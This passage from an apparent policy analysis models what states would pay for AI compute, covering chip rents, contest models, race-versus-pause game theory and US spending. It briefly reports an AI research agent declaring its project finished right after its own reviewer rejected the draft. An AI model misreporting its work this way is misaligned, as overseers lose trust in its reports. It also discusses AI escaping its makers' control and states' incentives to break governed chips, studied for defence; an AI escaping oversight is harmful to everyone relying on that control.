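where p is the hourly rent in that year, 8,760 the number of hours in a year, u the share of those hours in which someone is paying for the chip, c the yearly running cost, and r the discount rate, which reflects the fact that money is worth less the later it arrives.

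The example below takes most of its numbers from *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a June report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The report models a data centre filled with Nvidia's GB200 chips and estimates an initial rent of $10 an hour from May 2026 prices. It assumes that the chips are in use 70% of the time and last four years, and it uses a discount rate of about 6% after inflation. The example adds the assumptions that rents fall by 30% a year as better chips come out and that each chip costs $6,000 a year to run.

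| Year | Hourly rent | Income per chip | After running costs | Value today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10.00 | $61,320 | $55,320 | $52,189 |
| 2 | $7.00 | $42,924 | $36,924 | $32,862 |
| 3 | $4.90 | $30,047 | $24,047 | $20,190 |
| 4 | $3.43 | $21,033 | $15,033 | $11,907 |

The chip is worth about $117,000, so a cluster of 100,000 would be worth $11.7 billion. OpenAI's Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, was running roughly that many in December 2025. If each chip costs $50,000, including its share of the servers and building, the owner has $6.7 billion left after paying for them.

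That surplus depends heavily on the rent. If rents started at $5 an hour, the chip would be worth $48,000, less than it cost, and nobody would buy it for the income. Large customers with long contracts do pay less than the advertised price. Phillips-Robins and colleagues also find that 5% more revenue raises the value of a data centre by about 8.5%.

Market rents may also overstate what compute is worth on the normal technology view. AI companies rent and buy many of these chips, and some of these companies expect to build superintelligence. If those expectations push rents up, the market price already includes some belief in the race, and M is lower than the table suggests.

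A state that kept the chips for its own economy would value them by the productivity they added instead of the rent they earned. The low level of AI use found in August 2024 corresponded to a gain in labour productivity of between 0.125 and 0.875 percentage points. For a $20 trillion economy, that is $25 billion to $175 billion a year. This is the value of all AI use, and only part of it is due to the chips.

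### What a year's delay costs

Phillips-Robins and colleagues built their model to find out where companies would put data centres, but it also gives an estimate of what delay costs commercially. Their standard case is an American data centre that draws 100 megawatts and is worth about $10 billion over its life. The estimate of its worth covers twelve years of operation, including replacement chips, and a final value for the business. Opening a year late would cost about $550 million, or 5.5% of the total, while doubling the price of electricity would cost $441 million.

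A year's delay costs the data centre's owner much less than a year's income at full capacity, which is more than $2 billion, or nearly $200 million a month. Most of the income still arrives, a year later, and the owner also pays for the chips later. Discounting any sum at 6% for one extra year reduces it by 5.7%, so nearly all of the loss in the Carnegie model comes from ordinary discounting.

The report adds that a company developing its own models could lose more, because it would have less compute for research while its competitors moved ahead. The model's figure for delay does not include losses from this commercial version of the race.

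An attacker that already holds locked chips is worse off than a company whose building is late, because the chips lose value while they sit idle. In the table, about 45% of a chip's value comes from its first year, so controls that held for a year would destroy almost half of the chips' commercial value.

### Why the next chip is worth less

People use the first chips for the work that pays best. Additional chips go to less valuable work, or to customers who will pay less, and the rent on every chip falls as supply grows. Multiplying $117,000 by a much larger number of chips would therefore give too high a total. Slow adoption strengthens this effect, because a hospital that has not changed how it works can't use ten times as much computing, however cheap it is.

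Suppose the first 100,000 chips are worth $117,000 each, and the value of an additional chip then falls by 30% every time the fleet doubles. The 800,000th chip is then worth about $40,000. The whole fleet of 800,000 chips is worth about $54 billion, compared with $94 billion if every chip were worth $117,000.

The 30% figure is invented, and there is little evidence for the true one. Rents for older chips fall mainly because newer chips are better, not because there are too many chips. There was little sign of a surplus in the first half of 2026. A Wall Street analyst told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that anyone with enough electricity to run the chips would find customers, whatever the electricity cost. The value of an extra chip should fall eventually, but a state with few chips may be far from the point where it falls much.

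### Five races

Some analysts at RAND take a position between the two schools. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, lists five races between countries, a scheme he credits to work by Kahl and Mitre and by Predd:

1. to develop AGI;
2. to adopt AI throughout the national economy;
3. to dominate the global market for AI;
4. to use AI in the armed forces and intelligence services;
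5. to avoid a race to the bottom on safety that ends in disaster.

The value of compute differs in each race. In the race to develop AGI, it may raise Δp, the state's own chance of winning. In economic adoption and foreign sales, it adds to M until a shortage of customers or trained workers becomes the main constraint. Compute for military use might reduce the chance that a rival dominates. Compute does nothing to prevent a race to the bottom, and a government that rushes to use it might make one more likely.

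Jackson also takes from Ding the idea that a sprint to advanced AI would be followed by a marathon, in which countries put it to use. He expects accidents to be common during the marathon, so the important measure is the benefit of AI minus the damage. A country that manages the risks well could then overtake one that started earlier.

In a made-up example, the leader gains $100 billion a year from AI but loses $40 billion of it to accidents. A more careful follower starts two years later with the same gains but loses only $20 billion a year. The follower's total net gains match the leader's eight years after the leader began, so under these conditions the two-year lead is a temporary advantage. Jackson's argument fails if the leader can use those two years to stop the follower from competing, as the dominance school expects.

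CNAS takes a similar middle position. Its August 2026 report accepts that the United States or China might build AGI, but says the country that did would still have to apply it to gain wealth or power.

### How well the view fits 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to be slow even if capabilities improve quickly, so they said in their guide that neither a disappointing release nor a new breakthrough was evidence about their thesis. That position is consistent, but it means the rapid progress of 2026 can't by itself refute their thesis. The relevant evidence is about adoption and whether AI can speed up its own development.

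The evidence on adoption is mixed. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expected the largest American technology companies to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, or 2% of American GDP. Companies would hardly spend that much if they expected to wait decades for customers. But Jackson cites a 2026 Deloitte survey of firms that already used AI, in which just under a quarter made even moderate use of AI agents. Only one in five said it had a mature system for governing them.

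On AI research, the most direct reply is *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, which appeared in their newsletter in August 2026. The paper behind it, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and had the papers' authors grade the results. The agents were poor at backing out of dead ends. According to R&D World, neither spent half of its $3,000 budget, and one declared its project finished seven hours early, just after its own automated reviewer had rejected the draft again. Another run, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days and left about 100 hours unused.

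Two papers are a small sample, and OpenAI has released stronger models since. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that agents already make progress on research tasks where success is easy to check. The study is therefore reasonable evidence against the view that AI could run a laboratory alone by mid-2026, but it is little help in predicting what AI will be able to do in 2027.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about adoption is also weakest for AI research, where the dominance school's argument is strongest. An AI company that automates its own research does not have to wait for hospitals or factories to reorganise, because it uses the AI itself. Narayanan and Kapoor respond that research also has bottlenecks, including the cost of compute and the need to gather real-world data, and that even a self-improving system would face external limits when people came to use it. They concede in a footnote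 that they are more likely to be wrong if AI does learn to improve itself.

A state could also gain a military advantage without transforming its economy. *AI as Normal Technology* and *AGI is not a milestone* both explicitly leave out military AI. *AI as Normal Technology* observes that countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations, and says that nuclear power is the right comparison for accidents with civilian AI. That seems fair, but a government deciding what to pay for chips must also consider weapons. Armed forces are often slow to adopt new technology, so the normal technology view may partly apply to them, but a cyber unit of a few hundred people could probably adopt a new model much faster than a whole army.

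Narayanan and Kapoor have not changed their position much. *At a glance*, an index of their essays, lists *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, from June 2026. They also say that if they are wrong, they will probably be completely wrong rather than slightly wrong. This is a good reason to treat the two schools as separate possibilities weighted by q rather than look for a compromise between them. Narayanan and Kapoor would object to putting a number on q because they think there are no similar past events or precise models to base it on, but a government that has to set a budget must still act as though it had a value for q.

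### What a national fleet is worth

Narayanan and Kapoor describe even the high cost of training a leading model as insignificant for a state. The difficulty for a state under export controls is finding chips to buy, and it could be willing to pay a great deal for access to them on purely commercial grounds.

Assume, as before, that each chip costs $50,000 and that the value of an additional chip falls by 30% each time the number of chips doubles. The state would stop buying at about 520,000 chips, where another would be worth only what it cost. That fleet would be worth about $41 billion and cost about $26 billion, so access to it would be worth $15 billion. If rents started at $5 an hour instead of $10, access would be worth nothing. The prices that buyers in China pay for restricted chips may be a better guide to the value of access than rents in America.

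If the chips were useless without a foreign licence and the state had no substitute, $15 billion would also be the most it would pay to break the controls. If it could rent the same computing abroad at a similar cost, breaking them would gain it almost nothing. In the model in *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity*, an attacker never spends more than about 37% of the potential gain, which would be about $5.6 billion of the $15 billion. That is still more than five times the budget of the clandestine $1 billion project that *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* treats as its main threat, and the state could have reason to spend it even if it did not believe in a race.

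## What models of an AI race say extra compute is worth

Rents give a rough estimate of M, but no market prices Δp, the amount by which extra compute raises a state's chance of winning a race with only one winner. Researchers therefore have to use simple mathematical models. Nobody has yet won such a race, so the models can't measure Δp, but they show which beliefs would make it large and which would make it tiny.

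### Racing by cutting corners

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an early and influential model, describes several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. It does not include compute. Each team has a capability between 0 and k and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

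A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a working AI, 1 − e if another team does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team would gain by departing alone. When there are n teams and none of them knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses

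s = k / (e × n)

or full safety if that comes to more than 1. With two teams, k = 1 and maximum enmity, s is one half, and so is the chance of disaster. Halving the enmity removes the danger completely. So does doubling k, because cutting corners then matters less compared with skill.

The race is more dangerous when the competitors know more about their capabilities. At k = 2, two sworn enemies run no risk of disaster if neither knows its own capability or the other's. The risk rises to 33% if each knows only its own, and to 42% if each knows both. A leader that can see a rival close behind has good reason to skip precautions.

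Compute would be part of a team's capability. A team with extra compute could win more often, or it could take more precautions and win as often as before.

The model also implies that more enmity doesn't always raise V, the value of winning, though Armstrong and colleagues don't discuss this. Winning instead of letting another team win is worth s × e, the chance that the AI works multiplied by the enmity. When nobody knows anyone's capability, more enmity makes teams less careful, and past a certain point the fall in s exactly offsets the rise in e. With two teams and k = 1, winning is worth one half at both e = 0.5 and e = 1, because s falls from 1 to one half. The effects are unlikely to cancel exactly in a real race, but the result is a reason not to assume that a government which hates its rival twice as much will value winning twice as much.

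### The contest formula

To put a value on compute itself, the model needs a link between the amount each side has and its chance of winning. Economists have a standard formula for this, which Gordon Tullock proposed in 1980 for people competing for a political favour. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1994), in *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2*, study it in detail. For two states with compute x and y, the first state's chance of winning is

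p = x^r / (x^r + y^r)

The exponent r is the contest's decisiveness, not the discount rate used earlier to value a chip. If r is 0, compute makes no difference and each side has an even chance of winning. A state with twice its rival's compute has a 67% chance of winning if r is 1 and 94% if r is 4.

Nobody has measured r for AI. It would be low if luck, clever algorithms or stolen models mattered more than cluster size. It is separate from how much the winner gets, so someone can believe both that the winner will rule the world (a very high V) and that compute has little effect on who wins (a low r).

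The marginal value of compute is what a small extra amount would add to p, multiplied by V. Differentiating the formula gives

marginal value = V × r × p × (1 − p) / x

The product p × (1 − p) reaches its maximum of one quarter when the two sides are level, and falls towards zero as either side becomes sure to win. A higher r makes each chip count for more, but it also makes an uneven contest more one-sided, which lowers p × (1 − p).

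Suppose V is $10 trillion and a state with 1 unit of compute can add 0.1 units. If a unit is a million chips, this is the purchase of 100,000 chips considered earlier, which would cost $3 billion at market prices. The table shows what the purchase is worth if the rival doesn't respond.

| Rival's compute | r = 1 | r = 2 | r = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | $238 billion | $475 billion | $942 billion |
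| 2 units | $215 billion | $322 billion | $250 billion |
| 5 units | $137 billion | $77 billion | $7.4 billion |
| 9 units | $89 billion | $25 billion | $0.7 billion |

A more decisive contest makes the chips about four times as valuable when the two sides have equal compute, but almost worthless to a state whose rival has nine times as much. At r = 4, the state that is far behind would pay $0.7 billion for chips that cost $3 billion, so it wouldn't buy them for the sake of the race. If that state believes the bigger cluster nearly always wins, it has a reason to give up.

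Between those extremes, the value of an extra chip rises and then falls as r increases. A state with half its rival's compute gains most when r is about 2.2, and a state with one ninth gains most when r is about 0.7. The third row is close to the United States' five-to-one lead over China in the supercomputing figures quoted earlier. In that row, the purchase is worth between 2.5 and 46 times the market price, depending on r.

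For the state with one ninth of its rival's compute, r affects the value of the chips more than V does, though political speeches about the race are mostly about V. Reducing r from 4 to 1 makes the chips 126 times as valuable, a larger effect than raising V from $10 trillion to $1,000 trillion.

The amounts in the table assume that the race is certain to have one winner (q = 100%), so a state that thinks q is 50% should halve them. The formula also assumes that one side or the other always dominates. Any rise in a state's own chance of winning is therefore an equal fall in its rival's, so the formula doesn't need the separate term Δb × D.

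### Small purchases and large ones

On the normal technology view, each extra chip is worth less than the last. In a decisive contest with r above 1, each extra chip is worth more than the last until the state reaches a certain share of its rival's compute, about 58% at r = 2 and 88% at r = 4.

If a state had 1 unit of compute and its rival had 9, getting 8 more units to match the rival would be worth about $5 trillion to the state in the decisive contest (r = 4) and $4 trillion at r = 1. Getting only 4 more units would be worth about $0.9 trillion at r = 4 and $2.6 trillion at r = 1.

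The designer of a governed chip should therefore worry about how many chips a single break would unlock. A state that is far behind and believes the contest is decisive has little reason to attack chips one at a time, but a very strong reason to look for a flaw that would unlock millions of them. To catch up this way, it would also need its rival to stop advancing in the meantime, which the rival probably wouldn't do.

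For a leader with 9 units of compute against a rival's 1, another 0.1 units is worth $9.9 billion at r = 1 but only $66 million at r = 4.

### What two rivals would spend

If the rival matches each purchase, the gains in the table disappear. Two states that start level and each add 0.1 units still have even chances of winning, but both have paid for the chips. Neither could safely have refused to buy, because if only its rival had bought, its chance of winning would have fallen by an amount worth $238 billion at r = 1.

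To find where this ends, suppose that both sides value the prize at V, and let x and y now stand for dollars spent on compute. Each side keeps spending until the last dollar adds exactly a dollar's worth of chance, which means that its marginal value equals 1. If the two sides spend the same amount, p is one half, and so

V × r / (4 × x) = 1, which gives x = r × V / 4

With a $10 trillion prize and r = 1, each side spends $2.5 trillion, almost four times the $670 billion that the largest American technology companies were expected to spend on computing clusters in 2026. At r = 2, each side spends $5 trillion, so together they spend as much as the prize is worth.

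The equation fails beyond that point. At r = 3, it gives spending of $7.5 trillion per side for an even chance of winning $10 trillion. Each side would expect to lose $2.5 trillion and would do better to spend nothing. Baye and colleagues proved that in equilibrium, whatever r is, the rivals' combined spending doesn't on average exceed the value of the prize. Tullock and others had concluded from results like the one above that it could. If r is above 2 and the sides can choose any amount, their combined expected spending exactly equals the value of the prize.

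The extreme case is an all-pay auction, in which r is infinite. The higher bidder is certain to win, but both sides pay what they bid. A rival who could predict a side's bid could bid slightly more, so in equilibrium each side bids at random, with every amount between zero and V equally likely. The average bid is half of V, so the two sides together expect to spend $10 trillion on a $10 trillion prize, and neither expects a net gain.

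Experimental evidence gives these results some support. Baye and colleagues reanalyse an experiment by Millner and Pratt in which pairs of people competed for $8. At r = 1, the theory predicts that each will spend $2, and they spent $2.24 on average. At r = 3, the faulty equation predicts $6 each and the corrected theory about $3.90. The players spent $3.34 each, or 84% of the prize between them. Governments may behave differently from people spending a few dollars in a laboratory, but the experiment suggests that a very decisive contest needn't drive people to spend without limit.

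Governments may also value the prize differently. If one values it at $10 trillion and the other at $30 trillion, then at r = 1 the first spends about $1.9 trillion and the second about $5.6 trillion. The first would have spent $2.5 trillion against a rival that also valued the prize at $10 trillion. A race narrative accepted in only one country can therefore lower what the other would pay, but if both countries accept it, both spend more.

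All these sums are for compute in general. The share a state would spend on breaking governed chips depends on the price of other ways to get compute.

### When states would rather pause

So far the only choice has been how much to spend. Several recent models let states decide whether to race at all.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a front-runner and a laggard trying to build superintelligence. Each can race or pause. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if that side wins, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers, and pausing carries none. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing safely is worth 1 minus the winner's advantage, which ranges from 0 to 1 (winner takes all). In a catastrophe, each side loses C, which may be greater than 1. The model also includes σ, the uncertainty about whether and how superintelligence can be built. When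 σ is small, even a slight lead makes victory almost certain.

A state that pauses in this model can still win, so "pausing" is closer to slow, careful development than to a complete stop.

For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race with σ at 0.1, the formulas in the paper's appendix imply that each state prefers to pause if the other does once C reaches about 1.6 times the value of a safe win. Neither would pause while its rival raced unless C was above about 8.9 times that value. Between these thresholds, the outcome depends on trust. More uncertainty lowers both thresholds considerably, to about 0.8 and 2.2 when σ doubles to 0.2. A smaller winner's advantage also lowers them, to 0.8 and 5.9 when the advantage is 0.7 and σ is 0.1.

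The two sides behave differently if one is well ahead. With a capability lead of 0.3 and σ at 0.1, the front-runner pauses even if C is zero, because it will probably win anyway. The laggard keeps racing until C is nearly 4, because cutting corners raises its chance of winning from about 5% to 18%. Roussel and colleagues call this situation Subversion. It suggests that a state far behind won't necessarily give up, because cutting corners can improve its chances a lot even if more chips would do little.

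If capability is the logarithm of compute, the formula for winning in this model is the same as the contest formula, with r equal to 1/σ. A σ of 0.1 or 0.2 then gives an r of 10 or 5, which makes the contest very decisive. Under this assumption, racing gives a state the same advantage as having 16% more compute. A government worried about safety could therefore want extra chips so that it could take full precautions and still keep level with a less careful rival. Roussel and colleagues also include factors such as research progress and GDP in capability, so the 16% is only an illustration.

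They also argue that governments' estimates of C are rising, and cite open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park and the safety institutes that followed. This shows that people are worried, but it is weak evidence of what a government would give up, because signing a declaration requires almost no sacrifice.

Three researchers at RAND reach a simpler condition. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), two countries each choose between normal and accelerated development, and exactly one of them gets AGI first. Let G be how much more the first country gets than the second, h the chance that a cautious country still comes first against one that accelerates, and K the cost to each country if either accelerates. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if

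(0.5 − h) × G > K

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. The left-hand side is Δp × V again, except that haste, rather than chips, raises the chance of winning. If G is $10 trillion and h is 30%, accelerating is worth $2 trillion, and both countries will race unless K is larger than that. If K is larger, they are in a coordination game, in which each will hold back if it expects the other to, and race if it expects the other to race.

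In a coordination game, the price a state would pay for chips depends heavily on what it thinks its rival is doing. If it believes the rival is holding back, extra compute is worth roughly its commercial value. The same chips become much more valuable once it receives intelligence that the rival has started to race.

Abraham and colleagues also consider a version in which AGI may or may not arrive in each round, and both countries earn ordinary returns from AI until it does. Suppose G and h are as before and K is $1 trillion, which makes the net temptation to accelerate $1 trillion. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, mutual restraint is stable as long as a cautious country earns at least $111 billion a round more than it would by accelerating. If the chance is 50%, it has to earn at least $1 trillion a round more. So a state that thinks AGI is far away will mostly decide on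 commercial grounds, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. The condition is still demanding, because unless countries can punish each other for breaking an agreement, caution has to be more profitable than acceleration until AGI arrives.

Another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), includes sabotage as an option. In its first model, the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating, but they end up sabotaging each other. Adding wonder weapons or the possibility of a preemptive strike makes the competition worse. Root finds that repeating the game also makes the competition worse, whereas Abraham and colleagues find that repetition can support cooperation if the countries can detect and punish cheating. In both papers, cooperation is possible if the shared risks are large enough.

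Sabotage does not necessarily make states spend less on compute. In the contest formula, the odds depend only on the ratio of the two sides' compute. If each side destroys a third of the other's compute, the ratio stays the same and each is willing to spend as much as before, though both end up with less compute. Sabotage by only one side would change the odds.

### What winning would really be worth

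So far, V has been fixed at $10 trillion, whatever else happens. Two papers argue that the beliefs that make V large also make racing extremely dangerous. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival. It then points out three dangers of racing.

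The first is war. A system that could defeat a nuclear deterrent would threaten the survival of every other nuclear power, and a rival might risk a limited attack to stop it from being completed. Katzke and Futerman see only three reasons a rival might not attack. The rival might not realise what superintelligence means, but then there would be no reason to race against it. The project might stay secret, which is hard when it needs enormous data centres. Or the rival might think it could win, in which case the race is close and the leader has no time to spare for safety. Good security doesn't solve the problem, because a rival that can't steal the technology has more reason to attack.

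The next danger is losing control of the AI. To gain an advantage over every other military, a state would need very fast AI progress, or the others would keep up. That speed would leave little time to work out how to control each new system, and a system able to defeat the world's armed forces would threaten its makers' survival if it escaped their control.

Finally, the few people in charge of such a system would have the same advantage over their own country as over its enemies. Katzke and Futerman think this could end liberal democracy in the United States even if the country won the race. But that may not reduce V for the people who make the decision, because a leader who expected to be in charge might count this power as a benefit.

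Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing makes safety research less effective. Much of this research tests whether a system is dangerous, and the tests are useful only if someone can stop when the result is bad, which racing makes harder. Racing also shortens each stage of development, so if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use each generation of AI to make the next one safe.

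These dangers reduce V by less than one might expect, because V measures how much better winning is than losing. If whichever side wins has a 20% chance of losing control, and everyone would then suffer equally, winning is no better than losing in 20% of cases. V therefore falls from $10 trillion to $8 trillion. The state might still pay 80% as much for chips, even if it bitterly regretted that the race had started.

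The risk of war can lower V more, because a state may provoke a war by getting ahead. Suppose that taking the lead adds a 10% chance of a war that would cost the state $20 trillion and leave no prize. Winning is then worth 0.9 × $8 trillion, minus an expected $2 trillion for the war, or $5.2 trillion. If the war would cost $72 trillion, winning is worth nothing. These figures are invented, but they show that a large fall in V would have to come mostly from the risk of war. Mazarr doubts that either country could credibly threaten to attack the other's AI projects, so he would say that this risk can't lower V that far.

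Katzke and Futerman conclude that the AI race is a trust dilemma, a coordination game in which both sides much prefer restraint. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With those payoffs, a state should hold back as long as it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that its rival will. Verification could therefore be far from perfect and still be enough. They list on-chip mechanisms, inspections and whistleblowers among the methods that might provide it. The 11% threshold depends entirely on the payoffs they chose.

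### The racer's reply

People who favour racing answer that the other side will race anyway, so most of the danger exists whatever one does, and holding back only makes the rival more likely to win. *The Manhattan Trap* gives an example. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it doesn't, it thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build it and that the result will be either loss of control or Chinese domination. A government that considers loss of control and Chinese domination equally bad will go ahead, because 10% is less than 20%.

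*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the EA Forum, quotes an advocate of racing who says that a treaty would be almost impossible to enforce and that "there is no pause button".

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a state can never be certain its rival will race, and that racing makes the rival more likely to race by convincing it that restraint is hopeless. They don't say what a state should do if its rival were certain to race. They also think a decisive advantage is less likely than racers suppose, since it may require a lead of many steps rather than one. After allowing for this and for the dangers of racing, they assign a state a payoff of 3 if neither side races, 3 if it races alone, 1 if both race, and 0 if only its rival races.

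On those numbers, racing is never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races. A government with any doubt that its rival will hold back should therefore race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against taking the exact numbers seriously, but the problem comes from how the numbers rank. Their case depends on the further claim that a state can use deterrence or agreements to make its rival less likely to race. In the American example, a treaty that cut the 20% to 5% would reverse the decision.

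The reply is strongest once both sides are already racing. Before that, a government that buys many chips may start the race it fears, and its rival's response will cancel much of the advantage. Buying in secret avoids both problems, at least for a while. If restraint depends on trust, a state that has decided to race anyway has another reason to break governed chips secretly.

### Infinite stakes

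Baye and colleagues assume that the prize is finite. If a government thinks the prize is infinite, any chip that improves its odds is worth an infinite sum to it. In the contest formula, every extra chip improves the odds at least slightly, unless r is 0 or infinite. Equilibrium spending, r × V / 4, is then infinite too, so no state could pay it. Even the state with one ninth of its rival's compute, which wouldn't pay the market price at r = 4 for a finite prize, would want more chips at any price.

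If both states would pay more than they have in order to win, each spends everything it can raise, and their budgets determine the odds. A state that can raise $1 trillion against a rival's $3 trillion has a 25% chance of winning at r = 1 and about a 1% chance at r = 4. If either government wanted to win even more, the odds would change only if it also persuaded people to pay more tax or lend it more money.

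A second difficulty is that an infinite V makes every plan look equally good. A 60% chance of an infinite prize and a 1% chance both have infinite expected value, but no real government would be indifferent between them. A government that put victory above everything else would try to maximize its chance of winning and would treat money only as a means to that end.

Such a government would still have to choose between chips and other defences, as a fearful state with finite stakes does. If spending $50 billion on breaking a governed chip would raise its chance of avoiding defeat by 1 percentage point, and spending the same sum on submarines would raise it by 3, it should build the submarines. V cancels out of the comparison, so the choice is the same whether V is $10 trillion or infinite. The same test applies to spies, engineers, power stations and ordinary weapons. Cutting food or medical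 care to pay for chips would eventually weaken the state too. The most it would pay for compute therefore depends on how much safety the same money could buy elsewhere.

Time and materials also limit spending on compute. A government can borrow a trillion dollars faster than it can train engineers or connect a data centre to the grid, so it could not usefully spend all the money it is willing to.

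Infinite stakes may not favour racing. A state that regards conquest as infinitely bad will probably regard extinction the same way, so it can only compare their probabilities, as in the American example above. (Not everyone ranks the two equally. Katzke and Futerman quote the physicist Arthur Compton, who thought it better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity.) If extra compute would lower the chance of foreign domination by 1 percentage point but raise the chance of losing control of AI by 2, such a state should turn down the chips even if they were free.

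## What Washington says about the AI race and what it spends

American officials often describe AI as a race the country must win, but their government pays for very little of the country's AI compute. If it put an infinite value on winning, it would spend nearly everything it could raise. The value it places on compute affects how much it will do to keep governed chips secure abroad. If a treaty ever put governed chips in American data centres, the chips' designers would have to treat Washington as a possible attacker too.

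### What officials mean by winning

The official statement closest to Aschenbrenner's argument came from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress. The first recommendation in its November 2024 report was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The commission wanted AI and cloud companies to get multiyear government contracts, and it wanted the Pentagon to give the project its highest priority rating, which obliges suppliers to fill an order before all others. When chips are scarce, being supplied first can help more than extra money. Winning this race means reaching AGI before China does, and the comparison with the atomic bomb implies that the prize is military dominance. The commission did not say how much the project should cost.

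The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled *Winning the Race*, is more concerned with commerce. It opens with a statement by Trump calling for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", but argues that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards" and gain economic and military benefits as a result. The plan therefore treats winning as a matter of market share and standards first, and military strength second. Much of it is about faster permits for data centres, lighter regulation, and exporting American chips, models and applications as a package. It also recommends exploring location checks on advanced chips.

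Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025 to have the Department of Energy combine its supercomputers and scientific data into a platform on which AI can help with research. The order sounds more like the commission's proposal, since it compares the mission's urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. But it contains little about defeating anyone, and ties winning to scientific output, energy and national security. The department aims to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade, or about 7% growth a year, whereas Aschenbrenner expected AI to make AI research ten times faster.

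David Sacks, Trump's best-known AI adviser, has defined victory as market share. In 2025 he said the United States would have won if most of the world was using American chips and models in a few years, and lost if it was using Chinese ones. That August he also rejected the idea of a rapid takeoff, because the leading models were performing at similar levels and none was pulling ahead. This is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's position on decisive advantage, although they would not call the competition a race. Several sellers can share a market, so someone who defines winning as Sacks does can want very much to win and still have a q near zero.

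Trump himself is harder to interpret. He has said that the main thing that matters in the AI race is beating China (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but not what beating China would consist of. On 29 September 2026 he ordered the federal government to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in official usage (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). American officials now use "superintelligence" for ordinary chatbots as well as for the systems Bostrom had in mind, so an official's statement that the country must lead in superintelligence is no longer evidence that the official expects an intelligence explosion.

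That same day, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a one-page White House accord on safety. It calls for outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards, and Trump described it as "morally binding". Basu sums it up as pressing ahead and self-policing. If Trump feared losing control of AI as much as he feared losing to China, he would probably have asked for more than a promise.

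Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks with China on AI, has given a more military reason for staying ahead. After a summit in November, he said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This argument is about avoiding harm from a rival and does not require the United States to dominate anyone, so it belongs with the Δb × D term of the formula, the value of making a rival less likely to dominate.

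These differences matter because chips that serve one kind of victory may not serve another. Selling 100,000 chips to a friendly country adds to American market share but leaves fewer for American laboratories to train on. An official who expected a decisive advantage within two years would want to keep those chips in the United States.

### What the government pays for

The federal budget has no single line for AI compute, so any comparison with private spending is rough. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal puts civilian federal spending on AI research at about $3.3 billion in fiscal year 2025 and private American investment in AI at more than $109 billion in 2024. Company spending has since grown much larger. The table adds the 2026 estimate from Carnegie cited earlier, the Pentagon's budget request for autonomous systems, and peak spending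 on the Manhattan and Apollo programmes.

| Spending | Amount | Share of American GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian federal AI research, fiscal 2025 | $3.3 billion | 0.01% |
| Pentagon request for autonomous systems, fiscal 2026 | $13.4 billion | 0.04% |
| Private investment in AI, 2024 | $109 billion | 0.4% |
| Largest technology companies' computing clusters, 2026 | $670 billion | 2% |
| Manhattan or Apollo programme, peak year | about $100 billion at today's scale | 0.4% |

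The rows measure different things. The civilian figure covers research of every kind, and most of the Pentagon's request was for drones. Intelligence agencies keep their budgets secret. But even if the government spent all the money in the first two rows on compute, that would be about one fortieth of what the companies spend on clusters, and roughly an eighth of what a project would cost at the Manhattan Project's share of GDP.

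The Genesis Mission initially did little to change this. The executive order made the work depend on money Congress had already provided, and the Department of Energy's first large set of awards, in December 2025, totaled about $320 million. The original Manhattan Project cost around $2 billion in the 1940s, or more than $30 billion in today's dollars.

The government gets some compute without buying it outright. In October 2025 the Department of Energy announced Solstice, a machine with 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. Nvidia and the cloud company Oracle are partners in the project, and industry provides capital in return for a share of the machine's use. At the $50,000 per chip assumed earlier, the machine would cost $5 billion, more than the whole civilian research budget for AI.

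### Why company spending says little about the state's valuation

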